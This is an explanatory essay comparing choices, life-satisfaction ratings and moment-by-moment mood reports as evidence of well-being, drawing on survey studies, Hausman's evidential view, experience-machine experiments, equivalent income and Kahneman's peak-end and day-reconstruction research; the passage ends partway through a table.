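# Happiness Measures or People's Choices as Evidence of What Benefits Them

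## What life satisfaction, mood reports and choices each measure

Researchers have two main sources of evidence about what is good for a person, which are the person's choices and the person's reports about how life is going. Economists have traditionally relied on choices. Over the past fifty years, a growing number of them, along with psychologists and government statisticians, have also used happiness surveys. The two sources usually agree. When they don't, some researchers give priority to choices, some to people's feelings from moment to moment, and some to people's overall rating of their lives. Others would ask about many aspects of life, from health to freedom, and weight each by how much people care about it.

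Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, used imaginary decisions to find out how often the sources disagree. One decision was between two jobs that were almost identical, except that one paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep on a work night, while the other paid $140,000 but had odd hours that allowed only about 6. Respondents said which job "would give you a happier life as a whole" and which they thought they would choose. Someone can expect to be happier with more sleep and still take the money, perhaps to pay college fees. Most people named the same job both times, but nearly all the others expected to be happier with more sleep and thought they would choose the money.

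Both answers in this survey are predictions, since the respondents never took either job. Their happiness rating was a forecast of *anticipated well-being*, the well-being a person expects from an option when choosing. Benjamin and colleagues used forecasts because people have nothing else to go on when they choose. A bad forecast therefore can't explain why a respondent's choice and happiness rating favor different jobs. A person who picks the $140,000 job while expecting to be less happy in it either wants something besides happiness or is failing to act on what they want. Only later data could show whether the job would feel as they expected.

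### Choices, made and stated

Economists infer what people prefer from what they choose, which is called revealed preference. They usually combine it with *preference satisfaction*, the view (or just the working rule) that people are better off when they get more of what they prefer. A single choice gives only a ranking, but several together give a *trade-off rate* (the marginal rate of substitution), which is how much of one good a person would give up for a unit of another. Someone who takes the $140,000 job gives up 1.5 hours of sleep a night for $60,000 a year, so an hour of nightly sleep is worth less than $40,000 a year to them, on average over that range. An interviewer could narrow this down by lowering the higher salary until the person switched.

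Economists generally prefer evidence from real choices, such as which job a person accepts, because those choices have real consequences. Choices that people state in a survey don't have these consequences, but they can cover situations that researchers could never arrange. The job survey used the typical wording, "which do you think you would choose?" Benjamin and colleagues point out that a stated choice may sometimes be the better guide to preferences, because temptation, social pressure and bargaining within a family can all distort what people do. They also asked some respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose, which allows for people who expect to act against their own wishes.

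Even economists who treat choices as evidence of what benefits people don't trust every choice equally. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) explains that the theory identifies preferences with what a person would choose under ideal conditions, with correct beliefs, time to think and no temptation. Nobody observes such choices, so economists usually give more weight to those that come close to this ideal, meaning high-stakes choices that people make repeatedly and with plenty of feedback. Choosing a job only partly meets that standard, because the stakes are high but most people change jobs too seldom to learn much from practice.

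### Ratings of a whole life

*Subjective well-being* is how well a person's life is going by their own report, whether they judge their life or describe their feelings. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistical offices, divides it into evaluations of life, feelings, and a sense that one's life has worth and meaning.

The main measure of evaluation is *life satisfaction*, a person's overall rating of their life, usually from 0 to 10. By 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries collected it. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) uses the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" The OECD keeps "these days" vague on purpose because it wants a considered judgement, not that morning's mood. Policy analysts use the answers to measure benefits in *WELLBYs*. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one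 person for one year, so a hypothetical programme that raised 100 people's ratings by half a point for two years would produce 100 WELLBYs.

The Cantril ladder is closely related to life satisfaction questions. Respondents picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst, and say on which step "you personally feel you stand at this time". The polling company Gallup asks this question in more than 150 countries. The ladder may not measure quite the same thing as a life satisfaction question, because picturing a ladder seems to affect what people think about. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* reports an experiment that compared the ladder with other wordings. The standardised coefficient between people's scores and their view of their own social status was 0.54 for the ladder, 0.43 when the researchers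 took the ladder out of the question, and 0.31 for a happiness scale. So a country's ladder score may partly reflect how people there rank themselves against others.

General happiness questions are older and vaguer. Since 1972, interviewers for the General Social Survey in the United States have asked "Taken all together, how would you say things are these days", and respondents pick "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". One person may answer by judging their life and another by checking their mood. Benjamin and colleagues (2012) place such questions between life satisfaction questions, which are mostly about judgement, and questions about how happy a person feels during a typical week, which are mostly about feeling.

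Surveys can measure purpose with a separate question. The OECD version asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how far they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", and the OECD warns translators not to turn this into a question about whether life is worth living. The question should measure whether people's activities serve goals that they value, which can differ from how good their mood is. For example, someone nursing a dying parent might report miserable days and still give a high rating here.

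### Reports of feeling

*Experienced affect* is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. The most direct way to measure it is *experience sampling*, which means prompting people at random times of day to report how they feel at that moment. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Matthew Killingsworth (2021) used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", giving 1,725,994 reports, or about 52 each. Researchers can average such reports themselves, so participants don't have to remember a whole week and sum it up. The National Academies, the scientific advisory body in the United States, note that the burden on participants makes these studies hard to scale up. Killingsworth writes that he knows of no experience sampling study with a representative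 sample.

*The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) offers a cheaper approximation. Respondents divide the previous day's waking hours into episodes, like scenes in a film, most of them between 15 minutes and two hours long. They name each episode and note when it began and ended, in notes that stay private. They then open another envelope and learn what the researchers want to know, which they aren't told earlier so that the questions can't influence the reconstruction. For each episode they record what they were doing, where and with whom, and answer "How did you feel during this episode?" by rating twelve feelings from 0 to 6, among them "happy", "worried/anxious" and "tired". The procedure takes 45 to 75 minutes.

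The start and end times let the researcher weight feelings by how long they lasted. Suppose a respondent rates "happy" at 5 for a two-hour dinner and at 2 for a one-hour commute. The average over the three hours is (2 × 5 + 1 × 2) / 3 = 4, whereas a simple average of the two ratings would be 3.5.

Large surveys can rarely take an hour per person, so they often ask a single question about the day before, such as the British "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" To answer, respondents must remember the day and average their feelings over it. One person's yesterday may also have been unusual, so the OECD advises against using its own questions about yesterday's feelings in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

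All these instruments depend on *scale use*, the way a respondent turns an inner state into a number or a word. Two people who feel the same may answer 6 and 8, and researchers disagree about how much this distorts comparisons.

Researchers can also ask about much more than happiness and satisfaction. Benjamin and colleagues had students compare the options in each imaginary decision on twelve *aspects of well-being*, which are things people may care about in a life, such as their own happiness, their family's happiness, their health and their romantic life. Combining ratings of many aspects into one number requires weights. One proposal is to weight each aspect by its *marginal utility*, which is how much a person values one more point on its scale. If someone would give up two points of social status for one point of health, health has twice the marginal utility of status and gets twice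 the weight. This method uses both kinds of evidence, taking the levels from people's ratings and the weights from their stated choices.

### What well-being is, and what is evidence of it

Philosophers ask what well-being consists in, which is a separate question from what each method measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their answers into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, the philosophical form of preference satisfaction. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or people's desire for them.

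Hedonism, simple desire theories and objective-list theories each face a well-known difficulty. Robert Nozick argued against hedonism by imagining a machine that would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not only to feel as if they had done them. Derek Parfit argued against simple desire theories by imagining a free and harmless drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. Taking it would satisfy a great many desires, but it is hard to see how that would benefit anyone. Some critics find objective lists élitist because they seem to imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it.

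Theories of well-being are easily confused with methods of measuring it, as happened in economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists came to see well-being as the satisfaction of preferences partly because pleasure is in people's heads and hard to measure, while choices can reveal preferences. That is a reason to use choices as data, but not much of a reason to think that well-being is getting what one prefers. Everyday use of the word "happiness" adds to the confusion because, as Benjamin and colleagues observe in their 2023 review, it can refer to a feeling, an answer on a survey, or whatever people ultimately aim at.

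A theory of what benefits people does not by itself settle whether to use happiness data or choices as evidence. An economist who thinks people benefit from getting what they prefer may doubt that a smoker's purchases reveal the smoker's real preferences, and look instead at whether smokers report more happiness after a tax makes them smoke less. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters, may still trust choices, because a nurse who has worked both day and night shifts may show which feels worse more reliably by choosing between them than by rating each from 0 to 10. Someone who believes in an objective list of goods can treat low life satisfaction as a sign that a person lacks something on the list.

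The theory of well-being affects what to conclude when the evidence conflicts. Take the respondent who expects to be less happy at $140,000 and picks that job anyway. If the forecast is right, a hedonist has to say the job is worse for them. A desire theorist can say it is better for them, provided they understand what the job involves and aren't giving in to pressure. An objective list theorist would want to know what the extra money is for.

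### Where it matters in practice

In much of everyday life, people choose for themselves, so nobody needs to settle this question. It becomes pressing where there is no choice to observe. People don't buy clean air or quiet by the unit, and nobody chooses a bereavement. House prices near an airport give some indication of what quiet is worth, but only if buyers know how much the noise will bother them. Researchers can also use happiness data. They estimate how life satisfaction varies with income and with, for example, noise, and take the ratio. If a noisy street lowers life satisfaction by 0.1 points and an extra $5,000 a year raises it by 0.1 (invented numbers again), the noise is equivalent to losing $5,000 a year.

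Such sums depend on what period people have in mind when they answer, and researchers have made conflicting assumptions about that, sometimes for the same question. Benjamin and colleagues use unemployment as an example in their 2023 review. If answers reflect how life is going at present, the dollar figure is a one-off cost. If they reflect a whole lifetime, the same figure is, under some simplifying assumptions, a cost for every year, because differences in income tend to last and a spell of unemployment does not. The total is then many times larger. This supports the advice of Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the measurement of subjective well-being*, to distinguish several conceptions of utility instead of assuming that one quantity underlies every choice and feeling.

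People choose before they know the consequences, so their choices may be mistaken. They report their well-being after living through at least some of those consequences. Reports are therefore most useful when the consequences are hard to foresee, for instance because people will get used to a change more than they expect, and when habit or temptation drives the choice.

A finance ministry chooses between these measures when it decides whether to rank projects by WELLBYs or by what people would pay for them. Developers of AI systems face a similar decision. They commonly train chatbots on *preference feedback*, meaning users' or raters' judgements of which response they like better. They could instead try to train on *long-horizon outcomes*, meaning effects on a user's life that show days, weeks or months after using the system. Preference feedback can arrive within seconds of a response,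 while measuring long-horizon outcomes takes follow-up surveys and some way of telling how much the chatbot affected them.

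## The case for trusting people's choices

The most familiar reason for trusting people's choices is that people usually know their own aims and circumstances better than anyone who might choose for them. Suppose an official had to decide whether the $140,000 job that allows less sleep would be good for a particular applicant. The official might have a survey linking short sleep to low life satisfaction. The applicant knows how they cope on six hours' sleep, how much they owe, what they thought of their future colleagues and what the extra money would pay for. All of this can influence the applicant's choice, but surveys record very little of it.

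People also bear the consequences of their own choices. An applicant who misjudges the job has to work the odd hours, so they have good reason to think beforehand and to leave if it turns out badly. A survey respondent who ticks 7 when 8 would be more accurate loses nothing. Officials who choose badly for other people may not lose much either.

When people choose, they can consider the whole future they expect. Someone who starts medical school may expect several hard years followed by decades of work they like, and a report of their mood in the second year covers only the hard part. Benjamin and colleagues note that choices made under ideal conditions reveal how a person values life from that point on. Such choices can't reveal how the person values the past, because no choice can change it.

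The most important argument for trusting choices over happiness measures is that people care about things other than their own feelings. A novelist may want to write a good book even if it means years of anxiety. Someone with a family history of a disease may want to know their own risk, although the news is likely to upset them. A measure of mood records both choices as losses. Those who trust choices reply that the novelist knew roughly what the anxiety would be like and decided that the book mattered more.

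Some economists treat this as true by definition. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, quotes the formula that one policy is better for a person than another if and only if the person would choose it. That goes too far. If people care about more than their own feelings, as the novelist's case suggests, some will also care about more than their own good. A woman who chooses to give her brother a kidney may well be worse off.

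### Hausman's version: choices as evidence

Hausman accepts most of the practical case for relying on people's choices, but rejects defining welfare as getting what one prefers. Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. So getting what one prefers can't be the same as being better off. Hausman thinks this holds even for informed and rational preferences, though other philosophers disagree, as in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. For Hausman, preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. They can be relied on unless something such as a false belief has distorted them, just as a doctor can rely on a thermometer unless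 it is broken.

In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Gil Hersch sets out the conditions under which Hausman thinks people's choices are good evidence of what benefits them. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and choose with their own good in view. Hersch illustrates these conditions with a drink that contains arsenic. Someone who meets all three will not drink it. Someone who fails to meet one might, but that choice would not be evidence that the drink was good for them. They might not know what arsenic is, or they might be in despair and misjudge whether dying would be good for them. They might also drink it knowingly, because nothing else will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people contains the same poison.

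An analyst's next step should depend on what went wrong. If people have false beliefs, the analyst can inform them and see whether they change their minds, or look at the choices of people who already know the facts. If they are poor judges of their own good, more facts may not help, and the analyst needs other evidence, such as how people feel after living with the choice. If they are choosing for someone else's sake, there may be nothing wrong with the choice. In Hersch's example, a mildly hungry person gives a sandwich to a famished stranger, and the mistake would be to count the gift as a benefit to the giver.

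Choosing the $140,000 job can fail as evidence in any of these ways. The applicant may not know how irregular the hours are, or may know and still underestimate the effect of working them for ten years. The applicant may also want the money entirely for their children's college fees, in which case taking the job is weak evidence that it is good for the applicant. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, accepts that when preferences are not good evidence of welfare, there is little reason to satisfy them. Respect for people's autonomy may still be a separate reason to let them choose.

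Checking whether people are competent judges of their own good seems to require a theory of what is good for them, and Hausman wanted economists to be able to do without one. He relies instead on platitudes, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. Hersch objects that nobody needs data on choices where a platitude settles the matter. On the most charitable reading, Hersch suggests, platitudes show in which kinds of situation people choose well, and economists can then trust choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. For example, if pupils dress sensibly at weekends, a school might trust their choice between cotton and polyester uniforms.

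Hersch mainly objects that the same reasoning supports other measures equally well. We can also use platitudes to judge when people's ratings of their own lives are good evidence. If choices favor one policy and life satisfaction another, Hausman's account gives no general reason to follow the choices. Hersch is right that the three conditions alone don't give choices priority over other measures. But they do help in particular cases by showing when a choice is weak evidence, whatever the rival measure is.

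Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, gives two reasons for preferring choices to happiness data. The first is that the notion of happiness is too ambiguous, which is a fair complaint about some survey questions. The second is that there are serious objections to equating welfare with happiness. This has less force against the surveys, because a researcher can treat happiness as evidence of welfare without equating the two, as Hausman does with preferences.

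Sarch (2015) argues that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough as evidence of what benefits people. Heutel (2024) develops this objection using findings from behavioral economics that some people's preferences are inconsistent. For example, an employee may keep whichever pension plan the employer picked as the default. Economists often try to correct such preferences before using them. Heutel argues that Hausman and McPherson's defense doesn't justify these corrections, and that without them their view has implausible implications for welfare.

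### The experience machine

The best-known argument that people care about more than their feelings relies on a hypothetical choice about whether to enter Nozick's experience machine for life. In the 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, people forget that they entered, so knowing it can't spoil their pleasure. Everyone else can enter too, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

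According to this argument, if only experiences mattered to people, they should enter the experience machine, because it offers better ones. Most people wouldn't, and the best explanation is that they care about actually doing things and being in touch with reality. The best explanation of why they care is that these things are good for them. Neither step is a proof, since most people could care about something that isn't good for them. But if the argument works, even a perfect record of someone's feelings would leave out part of how well their life is going. A life satisfaction score could leave it out too, because a person inside the machine might rate their life 10 out of 10 even though its achievements never happened.

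Nozick's argument treats a choice as evidence of what is good for people, so Hausman's conditions apply to it. Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, put Nozick's original 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused seemed to reject part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, so they had the wrong beliefs about the option. Some mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which means they weren't choosing for their own good.

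Status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, could also explain the refusals. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life so far inside a machine, and then to decide whether to leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when De Brigard told them nothing about the life outside. Half did when the life outside was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and only 3 of 24 did when it was life in a maximum security prison.

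The prison result has little to do with the status quo, since few people would choose prison wherever they started. The version with no description is the better test, but its results are mixed. Far fewer students chose reality than in Weijers's test of the original, although the two samples differed and De Brigard had only 24 students in each group. However, if people simply wanted to stay where they were, a large majority should have stayed in the machine, but about half left.

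Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. The students advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. They had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring effects on anyone else. This time 55% chose the machine. Weijers concluded that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

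Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's two lives differ in pleasure as well as in reality, so someone could think that both matter and still advise Boris to take the much more enjoyable life. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online, of whom 73 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study as badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland did ask for explanations, though, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality in this version, so even people who care about reality only slightly should choose it.

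| Scenario | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original (Weijers) | 79 students | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an undescribed life (De Brigard) | 24 students | 54% |
| Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable (Weijers) | 77 students | 45% |
| Boris, with both lives equally happy (Rowland) | 81 online participants | 90% |

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, changed Nozick's scenario in stages, so the results give a rough idea of how much status quo bias matters. Removing irrelevant details accounts for 16 percentage points of the roughly 40-point shift toward the machine, asking about a stranger for 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality for another 12. Only the last change deals with the status quo directly, though advising a stranger may also weaken the bias. The bias therefore explains perhaps 12 to 24 points,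 too few to turn an 84% majority against the machine into a minority by itself.

Some of what looks like bias may be reasonable. In a later experiment by Weijers, 42% of 140 American adults thought they should enter a machine. Among 101 others who read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68% thought so. People may want to keep their relationships, and Weijers (2019) suggests in *There's No Place Like Home* that a preference for the familiar could reflect this attachment. De Brigard (2025) still points to status quo bias and risk aversion in *Reality Doesn't Matter*.

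The experiments undermine the experience machine as a decisive argument, but the more modest claim is still well supported, because 45% of Weijers's students thought the less enjoyable life would be better for Boris even though he had no status quo for them to protect. Most people seem to care about reality to some extent and to be willing to give up some of it for pleasure.

### Equivalent income

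A choice for or against an experience machine doesn't show how much pleasure a person would trade for contact with reality, and policy-makers usually need such trade-off rates. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has used these rates to develop a measure of how well off people are, called *equivalent income*. In the simplest case, a person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with full health, they would find as good as their present income and health. The method can also cover other parts of life.

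In an invented example, Ann has an income of 40,000 and an illness, and she would pay up to 15,000 for full health. She would therefore find a healthy life on 25,000, her "equivalent income", as good as the one she has. Ben has the same illness and an income of 30,000, but he would pay at most 3,000 for full health, so his equivalent income is 27,000. Perhaps they differ because the illness stops both of them from climbing mountains, which Ann loved and Ben never wanted to do. Ben is better off by equivalent income, but Ann is better off by life satisfaction, which she rates at 8 and he rates at 6.

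Koen Decancq, Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert defend equivalent income in *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* (2015). They object that satisfaction scores depend on people's aspirations as well as their preferences. Suppose Ann recovers while her income falls to 30,000. She prefers this to her old life, since she would have accepted any income above 25,000 in exchange for good health. But once healthy, she expects more of herself, and her rating drops from 8 to 7. Judging by the ratings, she was better off ill, although she would not go back. Her equivalent income has risen from 25,000 to 30,000, in line with her preference.

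The ratings may still be right about Ann and Ben. Ann may have closer friends or a more cheerful temperament, and an equivalent income that covers only money and health leaves those out. The measure also depends on what people say they would pay, so Hausman's conditions matter here. Someone ill since birth, for example, may have little idea what full health would be worth to them.

Critics also say that the choice of full health as the reference point is arbitrary, and this choice affects the result. If the analyst instead used the level of illness that Ann and Ben already have, neither would have to pay anything to reach it. Their equivalent incomes would be their actual incomes, 40,000 and 30,000, and Ann would be judged better off.

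Defenders of equivalent income have a good reason for choosing full health as the reference point. When two people are both healthy, it makes little difference how much each would pay to escape an illness, so it seems fair to compare their incomes directly. When both are ill, comparing their incomes can be misleading, because one may have lost much more to the illness than the other, by their own judgment.

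The rule that anyone with more money and equally good health is better off avoids reference points, but it conflicts with respecting people's preferences. Ann and Ben have the same illness and Ann has 10,000 more, so the rule ranks her as better off. Ann finds her life just as good as being healthy with 25,000, and Ben finds his just as good as being healthy with 27,000. If we compare those healthy lives instead, the rule ranks Ben as better off. A measure that respects their preferences has to give the same ranking in both comparisons.

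So anyone who wants to respect both people's preferences has to choose a reference point at which to compare incomes directly, and must accept that someone like Ann can count as worse off than Ben even though she has more money and the same illness. Full health is a fairly easy reference point to defend. It is harder to find one for working hours or family size, because people disagree about which level is best. In those cases, an analyst should at least check whether a different reference point would change the ranking.

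## The case for measuring experience moment by moment

Ann's equivalent income depends on how much she says she would pay to be healthy again, and her answer depends partly on how well she remembers being healthy. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argue that memory can be a poor guide to how good or bad an experience was, and that people who base choices on memory repeat its mistakes. They propose measuring how good or bad each moment feels as it happens. On their account, the benefit of a holiday or a visit to the dentist is the sum of these measurements.

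The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists now use it for the weight people give an outcome when they choose. Kahneman and colleagues call Bentham's notion *experienced utility* and the modern one *decision utility*. They illustrate the difference with a man who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the toasters, so an observer can't learn about the pain from his choices. They think people with normal memories are sometimes more like him than economists assume.

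Measuring experience moment by moment doesn't require believing that pleasure and pain are all that matter in life. The method is for cases where someone has already judged that experience is a relevant standard, such as when a hospital compares two ways of doing a painful procedure. The experience machine thought experiment is therefore not an objection to this use, though it would count against using the method for everything.

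### Adding up the moments

The basic quantity is *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. It is positive for pleasant moments, negative for unpleasant ones and zero for neutral ones. If u(t) is instant utility at time t, the total utility of an episode that lasts from time 0 to time T is

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

This is the area between the curve and the zero line on a graph of the person's feelings over time, with areas below the line counting as negative. If the person rates their feelings every minute, it amounts to the sum of the ratings.

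Kahneman and colleagues derive this rule from three simpler assumptions: adding neutral time to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged, improving a moment never lowers the total, and replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. These imply that episodes rank in total utility by the integral of v(u(t)), where v never decreases as u rises and is 0 for neutral moments.

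Analysts need the function v because ratings may give only a ranking. A pain of 8 is worse than a pain of 4 but may not be twice as bad, and the three assumptions don't determine how many minutes at 4 are as bad as one minute at 8. Analysts can add up the raw ratings only if equal steps on the scale are equally important.

The zero point matters because episodes differ in length. Suppose an analyst adds up raw ratings from a scale of 1 to 7 on which 4 is neutral. An extra unpleasant hour, rated 3, would raise the total by 3. If the analyst counted from the neutral point instead, that hour would lower the total by 1. Kahneman and colleagues think people can recognise the neutral point reliably, and they compare it with temperature. Someone who puts each hand in a different pail of warm water will eventually feel neither hot nor cold in either hand, even if one pail is warmer.

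A rating also has to stand for the same feeling each time. That is a fair assumption for a half-hour medical procedure but much less safe over decades. Kahneman and colleagues concede that it probably fails when researchers compare a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

Finally, the order of the moments must not matter. The order of activities still can, because an earlier activity may change how a later one feels. A strenuous walk, for example, is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. The formula accounts for this because it adds up feelings rather than activities, and the effect of the tennis is already part of how the walk feels.

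This reply works for an afternoon but is less convincing for a whole life. Two writers could have exactly the same mix of good and bad moments, even though one struggles for thirty years and then succeeds, while the other succeeds early and then declines for thirty years. According to the formula, their lives are equally good. Late success may make the struggle more pleasant to remember, but that can't justify preferring the first life, because the total already includes any such pleasure. Anyone who still prefers it cares about how a life unfolds as well as how each moment feels.

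### Why memory can mislead

Suppose a procedure causes ten minutes of pain at 7 out of 10. Multiplying minutes by intensity gives a total of 70. Adding five minutes at 3 would raise the total to 85, so the longer procedure is worse. But people may judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, a pattern psychologists call the *peak-end rule*. By that rule, the short procedure scores 7 and the long one scores 5, the average of 7 and 3. Someone who relies on memory may therefore choose to repeat the long one, even though it involves more pain overall.

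Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and others tested this in 1993 with cold water. Each of 32 participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half did the long trial first. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69% chose the long one. Of the 21 participants whose pain clearly eased during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

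Most participants knew which trial had lasted longer. In later experiments, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one. So people agree that duration matters when they think about it, but they tend to ignore it when they judge an episode from memory.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried the same idea on 682 hospital patients, who rated their pain every minute from 0 to 10. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but usually not very painful. Average pain over the last three minutes was 1.7 in this group and 2.5 in the other. Afterwards, the patients who had the longer procedure rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9 for the others.

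Over about the next five years, 53% of the patients who had the extended procedure came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they needed this one and what the doctors found. The trial is therefore good evidence that a milder ending improves memories, but weak evidence that it changes what people later choose.

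Patients' memories also tracked their pain better in this trial than the peak-end rule suggests. Their ratings of total discomfort correlated at 0.56 with their average pain, 0.44 with their worst pain, 0.33 with their final pain and only 0.10 with duration. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found much the same when they combined 174 results from earlier research. Peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluations, but the average predicted those evaluations about equally well, and duration had almost no effect.

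The better-supported criticism of memory is that it neglects duration. As a partial remedy, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average.

Neglecting duration does little harm when the things people compare last equally long, as whole days do. Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating multiepisode events*, studied about 800 people in each of the United States, France and Denmark. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, which reviews the limits of the peak-end rule, reports that these people's average feelings, weighted by time, best predicted how they rated a day, and that endings hardly mattered. It also reports that the influence of peaks and endings fades after about three to seven weeks, when people rely more on their general knowledge of such events. Findings about cold water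 therefore give little reason to distrust what someone says about ten years in a job.

People can also choose badly for reasons unrelated to memory. Kahneman traced his interest in the subject to a puzzle he invented in the late 1970s, about a patient who needs a painful injection every day and never gets used to it. He thought it obvious that people would not pay the same to go from 20 injections to 15 as from 10 to 5, although either way they avoid five equally painful injections. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, add that people underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Someone who says how much they would pay to avoid a disability may make both mistakes.

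### From diaries to a measure of welfare

To use experience as a measure of welfare, researchers need to know how people spend their time and how they feel while they do it. Experience sampling measures those feelings well but tends to miss brief events. It is also costly, though smartphones have made it cheaper. With seven random prompts in a 16-hour day, there is about a 7% chance that one will fall within a particular ten-minute procedure.

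The day reconstruction method covers the whole day, episode by episode. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*, used it with 909 employed women in Texas, who described about 14 episodes each from the previous working day. The researchers averaged the women's ratings of "happy", "warm/friendly" and "enjoying myself" on a scale from 0 to 6. Intimate relations scored highest at 5.10, followed by socializing at 4.59. Working scored 3.62 and commuting 3.45. Women who reported constant pressure to work quickly rated their enjoyment at work at 2.88, compared with 3.96 for those who said they definitely had no such pressure.

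This method also relies on memory, though only of the previous day. To check the method, the researchers compared their results with an experience sampling study. In both studies, people were most tired in the morning and evening and least tired around noon. Few people would guess this pattern, so the women were probably remembering their actual day. However, the two studies involved different people, so the comparison can't show how accurately any one woman remembered her day.

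Looking after children scored only 3.86, not far above work, but in earlier surveys that asked about activities in general, parents ranked time with their children highest. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues suggest that the general question brings out a belief ("I enjoy my kids"), while the diary records what last night was like. That is plausible, but the parents may also have been saying, correctly, that raising children is worth some bad evenings, a judgment the diary leaves out.

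Work raises the same problem. Of the 16 activities, it had the second-lowest score for pleasant feelings, but it tied for third on "competent", which the researchers did not count as a pleasant feeling. Counting it would have made work look better. No list of feelings would fully solve the problem, because achievements aren't feelings. A nurse who feels hassled all day may have saved someone's life.

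### The U-index

Averages like these rely on one woman's 4 meaning the same as another's. Kahneman and Krueger designed the *U-index* (U for "unpleasant") to depend less on how people use the scale. An episode counts as unpleasant if the person rated some negative feeling higher than every positive one. The U-index is the share of time people spend in such episodes.

Suppose Tim rates his commute 4 for "frustrated" and 3 for "happy", while Jim, who uses more extreme numbers, gives 6 and 4. Both commutes count as unpleasant because each man rates frustration above happiness. If each commute lasts two hours of a 16-hour day and the rest of the day is pleasant, both men have a U-index of 2/16, or 12.5%. The method still assumes that each man uses the scale in the same way for frustration as for happiness.

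The women in Texas spent an average of 17.7% of their time in an unpleasant state. The figure was 18.9% for those with household incomes below $35,000 and 16.6% for those with $55,000 or more. Depression made a much larger difference. The third of women who scored highest on a short measure of it spent 31% of their time in an unpleasant state, compared with 13% for the third who scored lowest. One tenth of the women accounted for 38% of all the unpleasant time. Kahneman and Krueger conclude that a government could reduce misery by treating the small group who are unhappy much of the time, or by helping people spend less time on things like commuting alone.

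They also warn that people choose activities that suit them, and that a pleasant activity may become less pleasant as people do more of it. Moving an hour from commuting to socializing might therefore help less than the averages suggest.

| Activity | Pleasant feelings (0–6) | "Competent" (0–6) | Share of time unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate relations | 5.10 | 4.57 | 4.0% |
| Prayer and worship | 4.35 | 4.45 | 10.5% |
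| Watching TV | 4.19 | 3.95 | 9.5% |
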